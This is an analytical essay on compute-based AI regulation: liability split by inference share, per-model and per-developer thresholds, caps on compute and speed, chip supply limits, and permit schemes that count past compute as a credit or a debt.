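American courts have accepted similar reasoning for medicines. DES was a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later, when few could prove which company had made the pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed the daughters to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share, unless a manufacturer could show that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. This was reasonable partly because the companies had sold the same drug, so a company with 20% of sales had probably caused about 20% of the harm. AI models differ much more in how dangerous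 they are, so the same rule would be fair only for a harm that comparable models cause at similar rates.

Suppose AI adds $300 million to a country's losses from online fraud in 2026. Investigators trace $50 million of that to one company that ignored repeated warnings, and the company pays that amount. All providers could pay the other $250 million in proportion to the inference they sold to users in that country during 2026. Training compute and total compute since 2022 would be the wrong measures, because a model retired in 2024 wrote none of the fraudulent messages in 2026. For a harm that builds up over several years, such as declining trust in what people read online, cumulative inference over those years would be a better basis than the latest year's.

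The division would still be unfair to commercial providers if many of the criminals used open-weight models on their own computers, since nobody would have a record of that inference. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits when harms from large models are too diffuse to attribute. This tax requires no estimate of inference and takes money from companies that can afford it, but a developer that was losing money would pay nothing, even if criminals had used its models to write many fraudulent messages.

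## Compute thresholds, caps and permits

Lawmakers have so far used compute to decide which AI models and companies to supervise, and have not charged anyone for it. Nearly all of their rules measure either the computation used for one model or a company's finances over one year. Proposals for stricter limits would measure other things, such as how fast a system runs or how many chips a country adds, and some would let companies trade the right to compute. Most of these rules give little weight to a developer's history. When they do consider it, it often entitles the developer to more computation.

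### Totals for a single model

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

"Cumulative" here means summed over the training of one model, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Each model is counted separately, so a developer that trains ten separate models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each never exceeds the threshold, even though it uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A newcomer whose first model takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeds it with a third of that computation. Adding up the counts for all of a developer's models wouldn't reliably give its total, because the computation used to generate synthetic data for two models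 is counted twice.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that keeping a model private may not exempt it from the rules.

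The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. France and Germany want to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the Commission can change it without reopening the whole law (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

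California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP per model, counting the original training run and any later modifications by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

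If the EU instead applied its threshold to all the compute a developer had ever used for training, splitting one large run into several small ones would no longer avoid the rule, although splitting the company might. But the rule would also cover a university group that used 10²⁴ FLOP a year for a little over ten years. A company that crossed the threshold would stay covered even after deleting all its models, because a lifetime total can't fall. Regulators would also need records of training from long before the law existed. At present they need records for one model, and its developer can start keeping them before training begins.

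Latecomers have an advantage whether the threshold applies to each model or to a developer's lifetime total. With methods three times as efficient, a rival could match a pioneer's model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the threshold. A lifetime total would widen the gap between them by also counting the pioneer's earlier models.

### Measures of a developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target large AI companies instead of particular models. In their sample wording, the rules would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

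Their case against model thresholds draws on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. In the same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model. It was better at programming than many leading models, but almost certainly took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Model thresholds also raise questions about what to count, and these will get harder as the technology changes. If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all the computation it performs for them count as training? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, should a small model built on that design also be covered? Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could answer such questions, but that different states would probably answer them differently and companies would arrange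 their training to stay just below the threshold.

A more basic problem is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer could fail to stop a spy from stealing a valuable algorithm. It could run hundreds of small models together as one system, or pair a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons with a weak model that has some. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly. A drug company can't do that to a pill it has already shipped, so it makes more sense for regulators to approve drugs one at a time than to approve models that way.

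Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They have no good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. If that happened, they would keep the rules for large companies, because the most advanced systems would still pose their own risks, and look for other ways to deal with smaller developers.

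A threshold in dollars also partly adjusts itself as computing gets cheaper, an advantage they do not mention. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, $1 billion will buy more than seven times as much in five years, while a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will get cheaper to reach every year.

Measuring cumulative rather than annual spending would make little difference for a fast-growing developer. If its spending triples each year, its total reaches $1 billion when its annual spending is about $670 million, roughly four months before annual spending reaches $1 billion. The change matters more for slow-growing developers. A company that spends $50 million a year would reach a cumulative threshold of $1 billion after 20 years, when it might be far behind the frontier. Auditors would also have to reconstruct two decades of accounts, including those of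 any businesses the company had bought.

New York legislators came closest to adopting such a test. The RAISE bill they passed in June 2025 defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total, with no time limit, on compute for training frontier models. The running total would seldom have mattered, because an ordinary model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million, so a developer's first one would have put it over the threshold. The total could have mattered for a company that made distilled copies of frontier models, which counted if they cost more than $5 million each. Such a company would have passed the threshold with twenty-one copies at slightly over $5 million each.

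Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Like California's law, the amended law uses thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the developer, so it no longer includes the cumulative test.

### Limits on total and speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building AI that people could not control. In *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that no more than 10²⁷ FLOP go into producing any AI model's output and that no system run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

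The first limit is about 2 to 11 times Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5. The second is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A system running at that speed would take 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations.

The limit on total compute restricts how capable a model can become through training, while the limit on rate restricts how much thinking a system can do before people have time to respond. A historical total can't replace the rate limit because it doesn't show how fast a system runs. A system running at a hundredth of the permitted speed would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, a total that a system running at full speed would reach in four months.

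Applying the limit on total compute to a developer's whole history would favor new companies over established ones. If OpenAI's chips achieved 30% of their top speed in 2025, the company performed about 9 × 10²⁷ operations that year, nine times a lifetime limit of 10²⁷. OpenAI would have to stop computing altogether, and its investors would have a reason to found a new company, which could use the full allowance.

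Under the original proposal, a developer could still run many separate systems, each just below the speed limit. To prevent this, Aguirre proposes building controls into the chips. A chip could be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit cluster size. It could also stop after a certain number of operations until a regulator renewed its license. Regulators could therefore enforce the rules without seeing the data or the model, and would need the cooperation of only a few large companies.

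Aguirre accepts that these limits would get harder to maintain. As chips improve, smaller clusters will reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the rules will apply to more people. Better algorithms may also require a lower limit on total compute, or make compute useless for judging what a model can do.

### Limits on the supply of chips

Governments can also limit computation by controlling who gets chips. In January 2025 the United States adopted the AI Diffusion Framework to control which countries could import advanced chips, how many they could have and how companies had to secure them (CSIS, *The AI Diffusion Framework*). Most countries would have been allowed to import roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, just before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, urged the administration to keep some system of country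 tiers but to treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better.

The national limit applied to cumulative imports, counted from a recent start date. A country that already had 100,000 H100s in 2024 could have imported just as many more chips as a country that had none. Counting earlier imports would have used up the first country's allowance, which would have helped latecomers catch up.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed a much broader limit in *AI 2040*. Its "Plan A" is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

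In the scenario's 2030s, countries use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. The proceeds pay for a "citizens' dividend" for people who have lost their jobs. The scenario also includes a looser limit of fourfold growth a year for the production of compute and robots. A permit for a chip differs from a permit for an operation because the buyer pays once and can then use the chip for years. An H100 running at top speed for five years performs about 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

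Requiring permits only for new chips would let countries keep using their old ones without permits, which would reward past purchases without anyone having to calculate a historical share. This advantage would fade as new chips outnumbered old ones. If the total stock doubled every year, the old chips would make up only about 3% of it after five years.

The United States and China would not trust each other's reports, so Plan A depends on inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the size of the buildings that house them. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware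 at less than $10 billion.

The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000 H100e. At 30% of their top speed, those chips could reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over four months. Plan A can tolerate this because it focuses on whether a secret project could overtake the open ones, and it calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. That calculation concerns hidden chips and how fast they can work, so neither side would have to establish how much the other had computed before the agreement.

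A government might also try to use millions of ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody could do this secretly today, because it would take 5–10% of all the computers in the world. If consumer chip production were on course to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would consider requiring permits for those chips too, or redesigning them so that they were useless for training AI.

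Limits on chips don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. One reader raised this objection when the AI Futures Project announced the plan, and wanted restrictions on publishing new methods. Another argued for much tighter limits on the chip supply, and guessed that in many cases these could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving.

Kokotajlo also suggests a smaller first step of requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and leave 20% for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it would have had to cut research compute by three-quarters or quadruple the compute it used for customers. If regulators measured the ratio over a company's whole history, the company could serve customers for several years and then devote all of its chips to one burst of research, which the rule is supposed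 to prevent.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's cap on compute for high-stakes training runs would not treat all operations alike. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, and

permits needed = operations × risk multiplier

A developer planning a run of 100 units needs 150 permits if its multiplier is 1.5. If better security and safeguards reduce the multiplier to 0.8, it needs only 80, which saves $70 million at $1 million a permit. The weighting partly accounts for the very different risks that equal amounts of compute can carry, but only as well as the evaluators can judge those risks. Because the limit applies to weighted compute, the same number of permits would allow twice as many operations if every developer's multiplier fell by half.

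Inspectors would check companies at random, and penalties would increase for repeated violations. If inspectors caught one evasion in 20, the fine would have to exceed 20 times the cost of the missing permits to make cheating unprofitable. Christoph also worries that developers would split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. Requiring permits for all training would remove that incentive, but would also cover thousands of harmless projects.

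Past compute has no role in this scheme if the regulator auctions the permits. A new company or a Chinese one could bid on the same terms as OpenAI if it had the money and the regulator accepted its evaluations. Christoph suggests that countries recognize each other's audits, and that some of the revenue pay for auditors in countries that have few. A developer's history would belong, if anywhere, in the multiplier, because a record of serious accidents is a better guide to its next run than its lifetime number of operations.

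### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi would leave training alone, because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. Their "AI Allowances" apply to inference and are meant to save electricity and help smaller companies compete. A government would give the allowances away each year, and companies could sell them or save them for later. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to distribute them. Under grandfathering,

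A = γ × H

where A is a company's allowances, H is its past use and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the total over time. Under benchmarking, which they prefer,

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's current output in operations, B is the electricity that a reasonably efficient company uses per operation, and C is an adjustment that regulators can use to reward clean energy or punish violations. The number of operations a company can then perform is

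F = A / E

where E is the electricity it actually uses per operation.

If two companies each perform 100 operations, and B and C both equal 1, each company gets 100 allowances. The first uses 0.8 units of electricity per operation, so its allowances would cover 125 operations. If it stays at 100, it can sell 20 allowances. The second uses 1.25 units per operation, so its allowances cover only 80 operations, and it has to buy 25 more allowances to reach 100.

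Benchmarking puts pressure on wasteful companies but doesn't limit total computation, because a company that doubles its output gets twice as many allowances. Basing allowances on output from past years would make benchmarking much stricter. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU's carbon market uses a two-year average. If a company's inference grew 2.5-fold a year, the average of its last two years would cover only 28% of the coming year's use, whereas the same method would fully cover a steelworks with constant output.

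They also use a simple model to show that permits reduce computation. Each company weighs the benefit of using more operations against the cost, and chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the ordinary cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for one, and k describes how quickly extra operations improve performance. With k = 1 and a = 1, a company uses 1 unit when permits cost nothing and 0.5 units when they cost 3.

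The formula does not include the company's free allocation. A company with permits for 2 units would use 0.5 and sell 1.5, while one with permits for 0.2 would use 0.5 and buy 0.3. In this model, the way a government distributes permits among companies affects their wealth but not how much they compute. This result depends on a fixed permit price. If a government gave out too many permits, the price would collapse and computation wouldn't fall, which is roughly what happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market.

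Saving carbon dioxide allowances for later is mostly harmless, because warming depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. In a scheme meant to limit the size of training runs, it would be a mistake to let developers save permits, because one that saved them for ten years could carry out a run ten times as large as the annual limit was supposed to allow.

### History as a credit or a debt

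Suppose a government limits three developers to a combined 60 units of computation next year. X has used 50 units so far, including 40 last year. Y has used 30, including 25 last year. Z has used 10, all last year, when it started. The table shows three ways to divide the permits.

| Rule for dividing 60 permits | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering by last year's use (γ = 0.8) | 32 | 20 | 8 |
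| Grandfathering by all past use | 33.3 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Equal totals, counting past use as a debt | 0 | 20 | 40 |

In the last row, the three companies' total use will reach 150 units by the end of next year, so each is entitled to 50. X has already used its 50 and gets no permits. If permits sell for $100 million each, the 32 that X gets for free in the first row are worth $3.2 billion. In the last row, X would have to pay Z that much to do the same work.

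Allocating permits by all past compute use instead of last year's changes X's allocation by little more than one permit, because most of the computation is recent. If past use counts against a company instead of in its favor, X loses all of its permits. In a fast-growing industry, therefore, whether to count past or present compute matters much less than what a large share should entitle a company to.

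A company founded after the permits began would get none under grandfathering and would have to buy every permit from its competitors. Under the equal-totals rule, a fourth company with no history would reduce each entitlement to 37.5 units. The new company would receive 37.5 permits even if it owned no chips, and X would have to buy 12.5 permits before it could run anything. Every developer would then want to create subsidiaries, so the government would have to treat related companies as one and exclude companies that existed only to collect permits.

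The two rules also give companies opposite reasons to lie. Under grandfathering, they would exaggerate their past use, and if the baseline year had not yet ended, they might run pointless computations to increase it. At γ = 0.8, each extra unit would earn permits worth $80 million. Under a debt, they would hide past use. Auditors would have to look for invented workloads under grandfathering and unreported ones under a debt.

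The same choice would arise between countries if an agreement such as Plan A divided new chips based on each country's past compute. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. If these shares are treated as 72 and 10 units, and the two countries agree to add another 82, grandfathering would give the United States 72 of the new units and China 10. Equalizing their totals would give the United States 10 and China 72. Neither government is likely to accept the split that favors the other.

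Under the second version, both countries would have 82 units after one year, and no debt would remain. For carbon dioxide, cumulative American emissions exceed China's by almost five years of global emissions.
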